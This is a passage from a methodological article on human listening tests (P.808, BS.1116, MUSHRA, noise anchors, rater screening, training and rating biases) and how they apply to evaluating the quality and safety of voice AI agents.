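Checks on hearing, equipment and attention are just as useful when people judge a voice agent. A rater who didn't hear the reply has no basis for judging its tone or advice. But the experimenter should decide which listeners suit the test. P.808 favours fluent speakers with normal hearing, in headphones and a quiet room, because they can hear small faults. A clinic's callers include people who have hearing loss, speak a second language or use a loudspeaker in a noisy kitchen. If the test is meant to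 show whether callers will mishear a dose, strict hearing screening would exclude the people most likely to mishear it. The experimenter could instead record each rater's hearing and report results separately for each group.

Published evaluations of voice agents can screen listeners much less strictly than P.808 does. *EgoVoice* (Kim, 2026) tested an assistant that watches a task through a wearable camera and gives spoken guidance. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw two versions of a video clip with different spoken guidance and chose the more helpful one or a tie. Each worker made three real comparisons and completed one attention check, which compared a human instructor's speech with silence. Workers had to play at least half of each version. Kim describes no test of hearing, headphones or background noise.

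Kim recruited 100 workers for each comparison between two systems and kept 252 to 267 of the 300 judgments, so 11 to 16 workers failed the check. If those workers were choosing at random among the three answers, about one other random guesser passed for every two who failed, which would leave roughly five to eight among the 84 to 89 workers whose answers counted. The clips also had captions, so a worker with the sound off might have passed by reading them. A spoken check with no caption would have been a better test of listening.

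Gold questions about content work only when the correct answer is beyond reasonable dispute. For example, an experimenter can play a reply that moves an appointment to Tuesday and ask which day the agent gave. Anyone who heard and understood the reply will answer correctly, whatever they think of the agent.

A dangerous answer is harder to use this way. A rater who approves of the bad paracetamol advice may have listened carefully but not known it was wrong, which is no reason to discard their opinion of the agent's voice. If a gold question is about whether a joke is offensive, the "correct" answer is only the experimenter's opinion, and the test will exclude people who disagree.

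### When exclusion removes the people a harm affects

Rules that screen listeners by their agreement with the panel are the most dangerous to borrow. In an invented example, 20 people rate how harmful four of an agent's replies are, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). Three of the raters have the regional accent that the agent mimics in the last reply.

| The agent's reply | Other 17 raters | 3 raters with the accent | Mean of all 20 | Mean without the 3 |
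|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books an appointment politely | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Snaps at the caller | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Recommends a dangerous dose | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Mimics the caller's accent as a joke | 1 | 5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The three raters agree with everyone else on the first three replies. But their scores correlate with the panel's means at only 0.58, compared with 0.99 for each of the other 17. Requiring a correlation of at least 0.7 would remove all three. The remaining raters would then all agree that the joke was harmless, and the result would look more reliable.

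The main BT.500 rule would keep these raters because they depart from the panel in only one direction, but it could exclude people who depart from it in both. People who speak a dialect might find a parody of it more harmful than outsiders do, and a blunt expression from the dialect less harmful. If such a person rated 40 replies and gave two outlying high scores and two outlying low ones, 10% of the scores would be outliers, split evenly between the two directions, and the rule would exclude that person as erratic.

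Some checks can find careless raters without comparing them to the majority. An experimenter can play the same reply twice and see whether the rater gives similar scores. The three raters in the example would presumably pass, because they would object to the joke both times. ITU (2014) uses repetition in eGauge, a method for identifying experienced listeners. eGauge measures how closely a listener's repeated ratings match and how well the listener tells items apart. It also measures agreement with the panel, which a safety evaluation should leave out.

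Giving a rater's scores less weight is gentler than excluding them but can have a similar effect. In *ZREC*, Zhu, Ak and colleagues estimate each rater's bias and inconsistency and weight their scores accordingly, without fully rejecting anyone. If such a method gave the three raters half the normal weight, the mean for the joke would fall from 1.6 to about 1.3.

As a compromise, Pinson suggests that experimenters who exclude people analyse the data both with and without them and mention any conclusion that changes. BT.500 likewise requires reports to give the mean scores before and after exclusion. For a safety evaluation, the report should also state how many people each rule removed from each group of raters. Otherwise a reader who sees that "three unreliable raters" were excluded cannot know that they were the only three with the accent. Even the full panel's mean of 1.6 looks harmless,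 so the evaluator also needs to check the individual ratings before concluding that nobody minded the joke.

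## Training listeners and writing their instructions

After listeners pass screening, training changes how they listen. Telephone engineers and broadcasters disagree about how much it should.

### What listeners learn before a test

Laboratory tests of telephone speech mostly use naive listeners, who have no special experience judging sound, because telephone companies want the opinions of ordinary customers. These listeners get instructions and a short practice set that ranges from clear to badly damaged speech, so they know what to expect before their ratings count. Laboratories also need the instructions to mean the same thing in every language, and the ITU publishes model wording for P.806 in English and French.

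Broadcasters train their listeners much more. In the model timetable for BS.1116, groups of about four people spend up to three hours in the morning on the same recordings they will grade in the afternoon. The organizer describes the kinds of damage and plays some of the worst examples. The listeners discuss what they notice, and by the end they should know "what to listen for". According to the ITU, this training can turn some people who started with low ability into experts for the purposes of the test.

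During training, however, the listeners must not discuss how they would grade a fault. They can help one another hear that a codec blurs the start of a drumbeat, but each has to decide alone whether the blur is "slightly annoying" or "annoying".

The BS.1116 instructions also deal with timid listeners. Only the hidden copy of the original should get a 5.0, but some people who could hear a very faint fault gave 5.0 to both recordings rather than risk a mistake. The sample instructions now allow only one 5.0 per trial, so listeners must give their best guess.

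Faults in a MUSHRA test are easier to hear, but ITU still requires training that covers every test signal and the full range of damage. It recommends experienced listeners because they give more reliable results more quickly. It also observes that most inexperienced listeners become more sensitive to faults after hearing them often. This sensitivity helps an experimenter who is looking for faults, but trained listeners can no longer show how an untrained person would react.

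### How long training lasts online

In a laboratory, people train and rate on the same visit, but online workers stop and come back hours later, perhaps having forgotten what they learned. In *Robustness in Speech Quality Assessment and Temporal Training Expiry in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Polzehl, Naderi and colleagues (2015) tested a remedy on people who rated speech through a phone app. The workers first heard 12 example recordings and learned what kind of damage each contained. Their permission to rate expired after a set time, and they had to repeat the training to continue.

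| Training expired after | Workers | Training sessions per worker | Correlation with laboratory | Average gap from laboratory (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 24 | 2.5 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| 40 minutes | 18 | 2.8 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| 60 minutes | 20 | 2.6 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 1 day | 33 | 1.3 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

Polzehl and colleagues conclude that training workers about every 40 minutes was best for this task, and suggest that more frequent training may break people's concentration. The evidence for 40 minutes in particular is weak, since the three shorter intervals gave almost the same results. The one-day group did worse, but the longer gap between training sessions may not be the only reason. Each group produced about 1,600 ratings, but workers in the one-day group averaged 48 each, compared with 89 in the 40-minute group. Ratings in all the groups improved slightly as people kept working,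 so the one-day group may have done worse partly because its workers had less practice. Every worker also trained at least once, so the experiment can't show how much the first session helped.

Retraining takes only two or three minutes each time, so a developer whose raters work over several days has good reason to include it. In their experiment on trapping questions, Naderi and colleagues made workers retrain after one day.

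### How much better trained listeners are

The best-known comparison of trained and untrained listeners is a loudspeaker study, *Differences in Performance and Preference of Trained versus Untrained Listeners* (Olive, 2003). The study compared how 12 trained and 256 untrained listeners rated the same four loudspeakers. The untrained listeners were audio retailers, marketing and sales staff, professional audio reviewers or college students. According to *Part 1- Do Untrained Listeners Prefer the Same Loudspeakers as Trained Listeners?* (Olive, 2008), the tests were double-blind and used four pieces of music and an 11-point preference scale. A machine moved each loudspeaker into the same spot so that its position in the room could not affect the result.

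Olive measured each listener's performance with the F-statistic, which is high when a listener rates the loudspeakers differently from one another and rates each one consistently. In its simplest form,

F = (ratings per loudspeaker × variance of the loudspeakers' average ratings) ÷ variance of the ratings for a single loudspeaker

Suppose two listeners each rate four loudspeakers four times. The first listener's average ratings for the loudspeakers are 3, 5, 6 and 8, which have a variance of 4.33. The second's are 7, 7.5, 7.5 and 8, which have a variance of 0.17. If each listener's repeated ratings of the same loudspeaker have a variance of 1, F is about 17.3 for the first listener and about 0.7 for the second.

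In *Part 2 - Differences in Performances of Trained Versus Untrained Listeners* (Olive, 2008), the trained listeners' average F was between 3 and 27 times that of the untrained groups. The retailers scored 35% of what the trained listeners did, the reviewers 20%, the marketing and sales staff 10% and the students 4%. Olive also cites other researchers' estimates that one trained listener is statistically worth at least eight untrained ones.

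These figures don't measure the effect of training alone. Olive compared existing groups, so the trained listeners may have been more able or more motivated before training. The F-statistic also depends on both hearing and taste. The students tended to give all four loudspeakers similar, very high ratings, and a student who heard every difference but liked all four equally would score as badly as one who heard none. Still, the reviewers listened to audio equipment for a living and scored only a fifth as high as the trained listeners, so experience alone doesn't seem to be enough to score well.

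Trained and untrained listeners ranked the four loudspeakers in essentially the same order, despite the gap in their performance. The trained listeners gave lower ratings overall. Olive concludes that a company can safely use trained listeners' preferences to predict those of consumers.

That is a good argument for using a small trained panel to test loudspeakers of this kind, although four products are limited evidence for a general rule. ITU is more cautious about BS.1116, whose results in principle apply only to the experts who took part. ITU wants those experts to find even faults that the public misses at first, because customers may notice them after using a system for a long time.

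Agreement between trained and untrained listeners about loudspeakers is also weak evidence that they would agree about voice agents. The winning loudspeakers had the flattest frequency response, meaning they reproduced low and high notes at an even level, and both groups evidently liked that. But a rater trained to notice flattery may mark an agent down for compliments that an untrained caller enjoys.

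### How voice AI studies train raters

*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) prepared its raters more thoroughly than many online studies do. The 1,915 raters, recruited from 22 Indian states, made more than 120,000 comparisons of seven speech synthesis systems in ten languages. Candidates first had to tell a clean recording from a clearly degraded one. Those who passed then made further choices and justified them using the study's criteria, such as expressiveness and voice quality. The researchers trained the people they selected on the guidelines, the software and the expected standard of work.

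During the test, raters read a sentence, heard two systems speak it, and either chose one of them or answered "both good" or "both bad". The software locked that answer, then showed six detailed questions about the pair, covering intelligibility, expressiveness, voice quality, liveliness, noise and "hallucinations", which here means skipped words or unintended sounds rather than false statements.

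Anand and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict the overall choice from the six detailed answers. It was right 86.1% of the time on languages it had not been trained on. Expressiveness and intelligibility contributed most to its predictions. They take this as a sign that raters rely on criteria that are stable across languages.

The raters' preparation and the order of the questions could also explain this result. All the raters had shown that they could explain their choices in the study's terms, and had then studied its guidelines. An untrained listener might choose a voice for a reason that none of the six questions covers. Locking the first answer stops the detailed questions from changing it, but a rater who has just chosen system A may then mark A higher on several of the six scales to be consistent. Each rater also judged 150 sentences, so after the first pair they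 knew which questions were coming, which may have influenced their later overall choices. A group of untrained raters who gave only an overall choice would have shown whether the preparation changed the ranking.

Safety studies often go further and train raters on a rubric, a set of written rules for assigning labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one in *VoxSafeBench* to check a language model that scored the replies of voice systems. Many test items contained a warning sign in the audio but not in the words, such as a child's voice asking how to use a power drill. Three graduate-level researchers, fluent in English and Chinese, received the rubric with 20 worked examples. They labelled 480 replies without knowing which system produced each one.

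Their agreement was high, at 0.83 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It varied little among the five kinds of item, from 0.80 for angry speakers to 0.86 for slurred speech. The study had no comparison group without the rubric, so the effect of the worked examples is unknown.

### What agreement on a rubric proves

One rule in the VoxSafeBench rubric shows why high agreement is hard to interpret. A cautious reply gets credit only if it mentions the warning sign. If the child asks about the drill and the system answers "Drills can cause serious injuries, so get someone experienced to do this", the reply gets no credit because it doesn't mention that the speaker is a child.

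The rule makes sense for a benchmark that tests whether systems act on what they hear, because a system that missed the child's voice could have given the same reply. A parent might reasonably use a different rule and count the reply as safe because it tells the child not to use the drill.

Suppose a system gives 100 replies to children. In 40 it mentions the child and withholds the instructions for using the drill, in 30 it withholds them without mentioning the child, and in 30 it gives them. Raters trained on the first rule would call 40% of the replies safe, while those trained on the parent's rule would call 70% safe. The raters within each panel could agree perfectly, but that wouldn't show which rule was better. Training on a rubric teaches raters its author's view, so their agreement shows that they apply that view consistently.

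Training for BS.1116 has less of this problem, because the experimenter knows which recording went through the codec. If the training taught people to imagine faults, they would fail to pick out the hidden copy of the original. An experimenter who trains people to recognize harm has no such copy, and can only check their labels against the rubric or somebody else's judgment.

Abandoning rubrics would make things worse. Each rater would apply a private rule, and nobody could tell whether two raters disagreed about the reply or interpreted the rating question differently. A published rubric at least lets a critic find the rule and object to it, as the parent could here.

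Developers can also separate hearing a fault from deciding how much it matters, as BS.1116 does. An experimenter can train raters to answer two narrower questions, whether the reply mentioned the child and whether it gave usable instructions, instead of teaching them that a reply is "safe". An analyst could then calculate both the 40% and the 70% from the same labels, and readers could choose the figure that fits their purpose.

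The second problem with training still remains, because it makes raters unlike the people who will use the agent. A rater who has studied 20 examples of misleading confidence will listen for it in the next reply, but a caller who wants to know whether to take a tablet probably won't. If trained raters say they would have ignored bad advice, we can infer very little from their answers about how many callers would follow it.

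### Dividing the work between two panels

Trained raters can identify violations that the evaluator has defined in advance, and untrained users can report their reactions. Presenting the two groups' results separately has a precedent in broadcasting, where ITU (1990) told experimenters to do so for expert and non-expert listening panels.

| What the evaluator wants to know | Who should answer |
|---|---|
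| Did the agent read out a card number that it should have kept private? | Trained raters |
| Did it skip or add a word when reading the dose? | Trained raters |
| Did it deny being an AI when the caller asked? | Trained raters |
| Which agent would callers rather speak to next time? | Untrained users |
| Did the agent seem pushy or rude? | Untrained users |
| What did callers think it told them to do, and would they do it? | Untrained users |

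Some questions need both a trained and an untrained panel. Suppose an agent gives the bad paracetamol advice in two voices, one confident and one hesitant, and 40 untrained people hear each version. If 30 say they would take the cold remedy after hearing the confident voice, but only 18 after the hesitant one, the confident version is more dangerous. Trained raters would miss this difference because they would mark the same violation in both versions, but they are still needed because untrained users might not notice the violation. The experimenter must also correct the advice before any participant leaves.

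A pharmacist or a doctor has to provide the medical answer, which the experimenter can then write into the rubric. In the earlier example where the agent mocked a caller's accent, trained raters can record that the agent imitated the caller, but people with that accent have to judge whether it was hurtful.

Untrained users still need clear instructions and a practice round. The telephone method suits them because it lets them hear the range of agents without being told which replies are good. If the same people must later work as trained raters, the experimenter should first collect their untrained reactions to every item. Anand and colleagues locked each answer before asking the detailed questions, but this protects only that answer, not the rater's reactions to later items.

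## Reference recordings and anchors

Two panels with the same training can use a rating scale differently. If one codec scores 3.6 with the first panel and another scores 3.4 with the second, the second codec may be worse or the second panel may be stricter. Experimenters therefore include recordings of known quality among the ones they want to test. If the second panel rates those recordings lower than the first does, strictness is the more likely explanation.

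### The known recordings in MUSHRA

MUSHRA's known recordings are the original, both labelled and hidden, and the filtered anchors. The hidden copy serves a different purpose than in BS.1116 because, according to ITU, MUSHRA listeners easily hear the faults but have difficulty weighing one kind against another. The hidden copy still marks the top of the scale, and the anchors mark lower points.

The anchors' cut-offs match those of two kinds of line that broadcasters used, 3.5 kHz for coordinating programmes and 7 kHz for commentary. A codec that scores about the same as the 7 kHz anchor therefore sounds roughly as good as a commentary line.

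But filtering only makes a recording duller, while a codec may make it warble. Listeners then have to decide how much warble is as bad as a given amount of dullness, and they will differ. The ITU acknowledges that anchors can affect the results and prefers ones that resemble the faults under test. It also wants an anchor to damage every recording similarly, and the low and middle anchors to score about 20 to 30 points apart.

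### Adding a measured amount of noise

Telephone engineers have an anchor they can set to any level. ITU's *Modulated noise reference unit (MNRU)* (2023), or P.810, describes a device or program that damages speech by a controlled amount. It splits the speech into two paths. One path leaves the speech alone, apart from limiting its bandwidth. In the other, the speech signal multiplies random noise, so the noise swells on loud syllables and vanishes in the pauses. The unit then adds the two together:

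output = speech + speech × noise × 10^(−Q/20)

Here the noise has an average power of 1, and Q is the ratio of speech power to added noise power in decibels, so a higher Q means cleaner speech. The added noise has a tenth of the speech's power at a Q of 10 dB, a hundredth at 20 dB and a thousandth at 30 dB.

The noise follows the loudness of the speech, but in the narrowband and wideband versions it doesn't follow the speech's balance of high and low frequencies. ITU (2023) added a fullband version whose noise has the frequency balance of average speech, and so has less energy at high frequencies.

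Engineers devised the unit in the early 1960s to imitate the distortion of early digital telephone systems. In its 1988 specification, ITU explained that engineers could test the reference distortion thoroughly once, over many simulated connections, and then describe each new codec by the amount of noise that sounds equally bad. ITU also hoped a common reference would make results from different laboratories easier to compare.

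### Comparing codecs from two different tests

Suppose two laboratories test different codecs but include the same three noise anchors. These mean opinion scores are invented.

| Recording | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor, Q = 10 dB | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Anchor, Q = 20 dB | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Anchor, Q = 30 dB | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Codec A | 3.6 | |
| Codec B | | 3.4 |

Codec A has the higher score, but the second panel rated every anchor lower. To correct for this, the analyst finds where each codec falls between the anchors on either side of it. Codec A is halfway between the 20 dB and 30 dB anchors:

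(3.6 − 3.0) ÷ (4.2 − 3.0) = 0.5, which gives an equivalent Q of 25 dB

Codec B is three-quarters of the way:

(3.4 − 2.5) ÷ (3.7 − 2.5) = 0.75, which gives an equivalent Q of 27.5 dB

Codec B is ahead on this common scale. Its equivalent score in the first panel's ratings would be 3.0 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 3.9.

The calculation assumes that the anchors sounded the same in both laboratories and that scores rise in a straight line between neighbouring anchors. It also assumes that the second panel was equally stricter about the codec and the anchors. That is reasonable if codec B adds noise, as the anchors do. If codec B drops syllables instead, and the second panel was stricter only about noise, the correction will raise codec B's score too much.

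Anchor scores also have sampling error, which carries over into the corrected results. If every score in the table has an independent standard error of 0.1, the 2.5 dB gap between the codecs has a standard error of about 1.5 dB, so these tests can't establish which codec is better.

ITU recommends using the noise unit as an anchor for expressing a codec's performance, but says experimenters should not use additional MUSHRA anchors to rescale results between tests. Scores can shift between tests even when the anchors stay the same, and two or three anchors may not capture the shift.

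### When the reference is not the best recording

A codec is supposed to change nothing, so a labelled original is the right standard for it. MUSHRA listeners rate "basic audio quality", which the ITU defines as all the differences they detect from the reference. A speech synthesizer has no original to reproduce, and it may stress a different word from the human reader and sound just as good.

Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking MUSHRA*, investigated how the labelled human recording affects ratings of synthetic speech. They recruited 492 native speakers of Hindi or Tamil, gave them live demonstrations and five practice items, and had each person rate 100 sentences. Each sentence came in five versions: three from synthesizers (FastSpeech2, VITS and StyleTTS2), a hidden human recording and an anchor. They published the resulting 246,000 ratings, 500 per person, as a dataset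 called MANGO.

Of these listeners, 113 in Hindi and 100 in Tamil took a standard MUSHRA test. As a check, 15 listeners in each language then compared each synthesizer with the human recording, without knowing which was which. They used a scale from −3 to +3, where a positive score favours the synthesizer.

| Voice | Hindi, MUSHRA | Hindi, against human | Tamil, MUSHRA | Tamil, against human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
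| Human recording | 84.2 | | 85.2 | |
| StyleTTS2 | 66.7 | −0.11 | 71.4 | +0.24 |
| VITS | 67.7 | −0.10 | 65.7 | −0.57 |
| FastSpeech2 | 64.2 | −0.66 | 65.0 | −0.60 |

In the MUSHRA test, the best synthesizer scored about 17 points below the human in Hindi and 14 in Tamil. In the blind comparison, the two best Hindi systems scored only about a tenth of a point below the human. Tamil listeners preferred StyleTTS2 in 54% of comparisons and the human in 41%.

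Random error does not explain the MUSHRA gap. In a further Hindi test, listeners rated VITS twice without being told, and the two copies scored 69.0 and 68.5. But listeners who share a bias can also give repeatable scores.

Varadhan and colleagues call the likely cause reference-matching bias, where listeners rate a voice higher for resembling the labelled recording, even if the resemblance doesn't make it better. In a survey of 89 participants, 55% said they preferred one of two sample voices because it was closer to the reference. But the survey listed that reason as an answer option, which may have encouraged people to choose it.

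They also cite the Hindi anchor, a human recording with the high frequencies filtered out. It scored 70.8, above all three synthesizers, and they suggest that listeners rated it highly because it had the same intonation as the reference. This evidence is weaker, because the anchor still beat the best synthesizer by about three points when another group rated the voices without a labelled reference. Perhaps Hindi listeners simply preferred slightly muffled human speech to these synthesizers.

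The Tamil test used a different anchor, a deliberately spoiled version of StyleTTS2 with flattened pitch, slow delivery, mispronunciations and some skipped or repeated words. It scored 20.1. Varadhan and colleagues conclude that a good anchor can lower other systems' scores while a bad one has no effect, and they see merit in leaving anchors out. But they tried only one anchor per language in the standard test, so differences in language, panel or the set of synthetic voices could also explain the anchors' apparent effects.

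### Removing the label and adding scoresheets

Other groups of listeners each took one of three modified tests. The first kept the hidden human recording but removed the labelled one. The second kept the labelled recording and gave listeners a scoresheet. The third made both changes.

| Version | Listeners (Hindi, Tamil) | Hindi: human | Hindi: best synthesizer | Tamil: human | Tamil: best synthesizer |
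|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MUSHRA | 113, 100 | 84.2 | 67.7 | 85.2 | 71.4 |
| No labelled reference | 102, 97 | 76.4 | 68.8 | 78.7 | 76.6 |
| Scoresheet | 20, 20 | 90.9 | 75.6 | 94.6 | 88.8 |
| Both changes | 20, 20 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 96.0 | 91.1 |

Removing the label cut the gap between the human recording and the best synthesizer from 16.5 points to 7.6 in Hindi and from 13.8 to 2.1 in Tamil. In Hindi, nearly 90% of the change came from lower scores for the human recording, and the best synthesizer gained only about a point. In Tamil, lower scores for the human recording accounted for just over half of the change. The label seems to have raised the human recording's score at least as much as it lowered the synthesizers' scores. This is plausible because a listener who has the labelled recording can look for the identical hidden copy and give it a high mark.

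The scoresheet addresses a different problem. When the survey described one voice with excellent quality but two mispronounced words, and another with average quality but no mistakes, 56% of participants favoured the first and 33% the second. A single rating leaves each listener to settle such trade-offs alone. With the scoresheet, listeners rate liveliness, voice quality and rhythm from 0 to 100 and count six kinds of mistake. A formula averages the three ratings and subtracts

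- 25 points for each skipped word
- 10 for each severe mispronunciation
- 5 for each mild mispronunciation, unnatural pause or change of speed, digital artifact or sudden change in energy.

A voice with ratings of 90, 85 and 95 starts with a score of 90. One mild mispronunciation and one click lower the score to 80, and a skipped word would lower it to 55. Listeners could revise their answers if the result seemed wrong, but did so in only 1.3% of cases.

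Compared with standard MUSHRA, the scoresheet reduced the standard deviation of the scores by 43% in Hindi and 53% in Tamil. Part of the reduction comes from the form's suggested scores, which keep ratings in the upper part of the scale: 100 for a human-like rhythm, 85 for one that is slightly off and 60 for one that is much too fast or slow. But the gap between the best synthesizer and FastSpeech2 hardly changed, going from 6.4 to 6.5 points in Tamil and from 3.5 to 2.9 in Hindi. The scoresheet therefore made the systems easier to tell apart, although the test took nearly twice as long.

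The scoresheets also show what went wrong. In Hindi, FastSpeech2 pronounced words well but skipped some and had poor rhythm and intonation. A developer testing a clinic's agent that reads out doses might want a skipped word to lower the score far more than five clicks would. Varadhan and colleagues expect users of the formula to adjust its weights.

In a smaller English study, 30 listeners took each MUSHRA version. Combining both changes narrowed the gap between the human and the best synthesizer from 9.3 points to 1.1, but did not significantly reduce the scatter.

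No synthesizer ranked above the human recording in any version of MUSHRA, even in Tamil and English, where listeners favoured StyleTTS2 in the blind comparison. A blind comparison is the safer way to test whether a synthetic voice is as good as a human one. Developers who want several voices rated together should at least leave the human recording unlabelled.

### Anchors for harm

An anchor for content would be a reply whose severity the evaluator already knows. Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, made something close to a set of these to test AI models as judges of spoken conversations. They started with 100 harmless synthetic dialogues of 3 to 10 turns. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rewrote one turn at a time to fit one of eight categories, such as harassment, deception or self-harm, and one of five levels of severity. A synthesizer then spoke the new turn in the original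 speaker's voice, and the other turns stayed the same. This produced 24,000 unsafe versions.

To check that people could recognize the harm, Ivry and Watanabe gave five raters 60 safe dialogues and 100 unsafe ones, 20 at each level. The raters heard the audio and read the transcript. They had written definitions of the categories and levels but no worked examples, and they didn't know which turn, if any, had been changed.

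| Intended severity | Definition, in brief | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Original dialogue | 15.3% |
| 1 | Barely noticeable negativity or unease | 90% |
| 2 | Slight frustration or a mild complaint | 96% |
| 3 | Implied threats or clear negativity | 100% |
| 4 | Direct threats or clear intent to harm | 100% |
| 5 | Explicit violence or dangerous statements | 100% |

Overall, the raters recognized 97% of the unsafe dialogues. They also flagged 15% of the safe ones (about 46 of 300 judgments). False alarms at that rate become a serious problem when real harm is rare. The raters may have been primed to find harm, since most of the dialogues they heard contained some.

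The raters were less exact about how severe the harm was. When they recognized a dialogue as unsafe, their rating was within one level of the intended one 83.5% of the time, compared with 52% for random choice. The correlation between intended and perceived severity was 0.59. Raters can therefore put such items in rough order but often confuse neighbouring levels, so an evaluator would do better with three widely spaced anchors than with all five.

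The detection rate for the mildest level may be too high, because the safe dialogues were apparently the untouched originals, while every unsafe one contained a newly synthesized turn. A slight change in the voice could have alerted raters before they considered the words. An evaluator who builds anchors this way should also re-synthesize one harmless turn in each safe dialogue, as Ivry and Watanabe did when they tested the AI judges.

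Their definitions are also a poor fit for some harms. An agent that calmly tells the caller to take more paracetamol makes no threat and shows no frustration. One rater might place it at level 5 as a dangerous statement, while another might hear nothing negative and call it safe. Severity anchors for medical advice would have to vary the likely injury. For the caller who has already taken the maximum daily dose, a series might run like this:

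- "Don't take it, because it contains more paracetamol."
- "One dose should be fine."
- "Take it every four hours for the next few days."

Pharmacists could agree on this order even if they disagreed about the best wording of the first reply. Severity anchors are feasible because the evaluator only has to know that one reply is clearly worse than another.

The resulting scale would be much cruder than Q. Nobody can measure whether the first and second anchor replies are as far apart as the second and third, so a number interpolated between them would have no clear meaning. If raters place a new reply between the second and third anchors, the evaluator can report that they judged it worse than one and better than the other.

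### Why an ideal reply makes a poor reference

A MUSHRA test for content would also need a reply at the top of the scale, but most questions have many good answers. An agent could refuse the cold remedy and explain why, ask what else the caller has taken today, or suggest a remedy without paracetamol and offer to connect a pharmacist. If the evaluator labelled the refusal as the reference, raters might mark down the suggested alternative for being different, even though it is more helpful. In the MANGO study, the reference label affected ratings even though every voice spoke the same sentence. Agents' replies also differ in wording and substance, which gives raters far more to compare with the reference.

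A single reference suits tasks with one right result. If a caller asks the agent to read back a booking code, the evaluator can count any difference from the correct code as a mistake. For open questions, the evaluator can mix several good replies of different kinds, unlabeled, into the test items. If raters give one of these replies a low score, the evaluator should find out why before excluding any raters, because they may have noticed a flaw in it.

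### Who decides an anchor's severity

An engineer sets the ratio Q on the noise unit, and anyone with the right equipment can check it. Ivry and Watanabe's levels have no such independent check. The researchers defined the levels, GPT-4o wrote turns to match, and five raters who had read the same definitions largely agreed. Their agreement shows that the turns fit the definitions, but not that a mild complaint belongs on a scale of harm or that a level 3 deception is as bad as a level 3 threat.

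As with a rubric, who should set an anchor's severity depends on the harm. For example, a pharmacist should rate a dose, and the people targeted by an insult should rate that. The evaluator should publish the anchors, who rated them and how much the raters disagreed.

Replies make bad anchors when groups of raters disagree about them. In the invented panel described earlier, everyone agreed about the polite booking, the snapping reply and the dangerous dose, so those three could be anchors once a pharmacist had confirmed that the dose was dangerous. The joke about the caller's accent would be a bad anchor because the raters who had that accent disagreed with everyone else about it. If the evaluator used the majority's rating of the joke, those raters would have to judge every other reply against a scale on which mocking their accent counts as harmless.

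## How the other items in a test shift the ratings

Listeners rate a recording partly by comparing it with whatever else they hear in the test, whether or not the experimenter meant those items as anchors. The same recording can therefore score differently in two tests that use the same question and scale.

### Stretching the scale

Listeners tend to use the whole rating scale, however similar the recordings are. This is range-equalizing bias, also known as the "rubber ruler" effect. In its extreme form, listeners would give the worst recording in the test a 1 and the best a 5, and place the others in proportion:

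score = 1 + 4 × (quality − worst) ÷ (best − worst)

Suppose listeners give the worst voice in a test a 1 and the best a 5, and space the others in proportion to their true quality. A synthetic voice with a true quality of 70 out of 100 then scores 1 + 4 × 50/80 = 3.5 in a test of voices ranging from 20 to 100. If the experimenter drops the weakest voices, so that the range is 60 to 100, the same voice scores 1 + 4 × 10/40 = 2.0.

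Real listeners also stretch the scale, though less than this, even in MUSHRA, which includes the original and anchors to hold the scale steady. Zielinski, Hardisty and colleagues (2007) ran two MUSHRA experiments and found systematic discrepancies of up to 22% of the scale. They attributed these to range equalizing and stimulus spacing bias. Zieliński (2015) separates the two effects in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias*. Changing the range of quality moved scores by up to 13% of the scale, and changing the spacing moved them by up to 22%.

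### Spacing the scores evenly

Stimulus spacing bias is listeners' tendency to leave similar gaps between neighbouring scores, even when some recordings are almost alike and others are very different. Zieliński showed this in a 2015 experiment in which listeners rated 11 versions of a jazz-rock recording, each with the frequencies above a different cutoff removed. One set contained mostly mild filtering and the other mostly severe filtering. Both included the original, the two standard anchors at 3.5 and 7 kHz, and the same three other versions.

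The 7 kHz anchor was third from the bottom in the mild set and fourth from the top in the severe set. If listeners had spaced their scores evenly from 0 to 100, it would have scored 20 in the first set and 70 in the second, a difference of 50 points. The actual difference was 27 points, a little over half of that. The scores of the original and the lowest anchor hardly changed, because they were at the ends of the scale in both sets.

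Showing listeners one slider at a time did not reduce the bias, although Zieliński had suspected that the MUSHRA screen caused it by showing a row of sliders that listeners might like to spread out neatly. The 120 listeners had never taken a listening test before. The earlier studies, with experienced listeners, found smaller maximum shifts of 22% and 17%, so Zieliński tentatively concludes that novices may be more susceptible to the bias.

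Listeners also tend to use each answer about equally often. If 16 of 20 recordings are nearly perfect, a listener may feel that 16 "excellents" are too many and start rating some of them "good" because of trivial flaws.

Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe a psychological theory that combines these habits, Parducci's range-frequency theory. In its usual form,

judgment = w × range position + (1 − w) × rank position

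Range position is how far an item lies between the lowest and highest items in the set. Rank position is the share of the other items that fall below it. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much range position counts. In Zieliński's experiment, the 7 kHz anchor had the same range position in both sets, but its rank position was 0.2 in one and 0.7 in the other. The 27-point difference between its ratings implies that rank position had a weight of about 0.55. This is a rough estimate from a single item, but it suggests that rank position can matter as much as range position.

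### From 187 systems to the best 11

Developers of synthetic speech unintentionally narrow the range of quality in their tests, because they compare each new system with the best recent ones. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured how this affects ratings. They started with a test in which listeners had rated 187 systems from more than a decade of research, with some human speech among them. They then ran four new tests, each with roughly the top half of the systems in the one before. The 200 new listeners were native English speakers, and nobody took part in more than one test.

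| Systems in the test | Ratings per system | Largest fall from original score | Significant differences among the top 11 | Rank correlation with original, top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | | 2 | |
| 93 | 128 | 1.05 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 256 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 384 | 0.89 | 25 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 384 | 1.28 | 25 | 0.31 |

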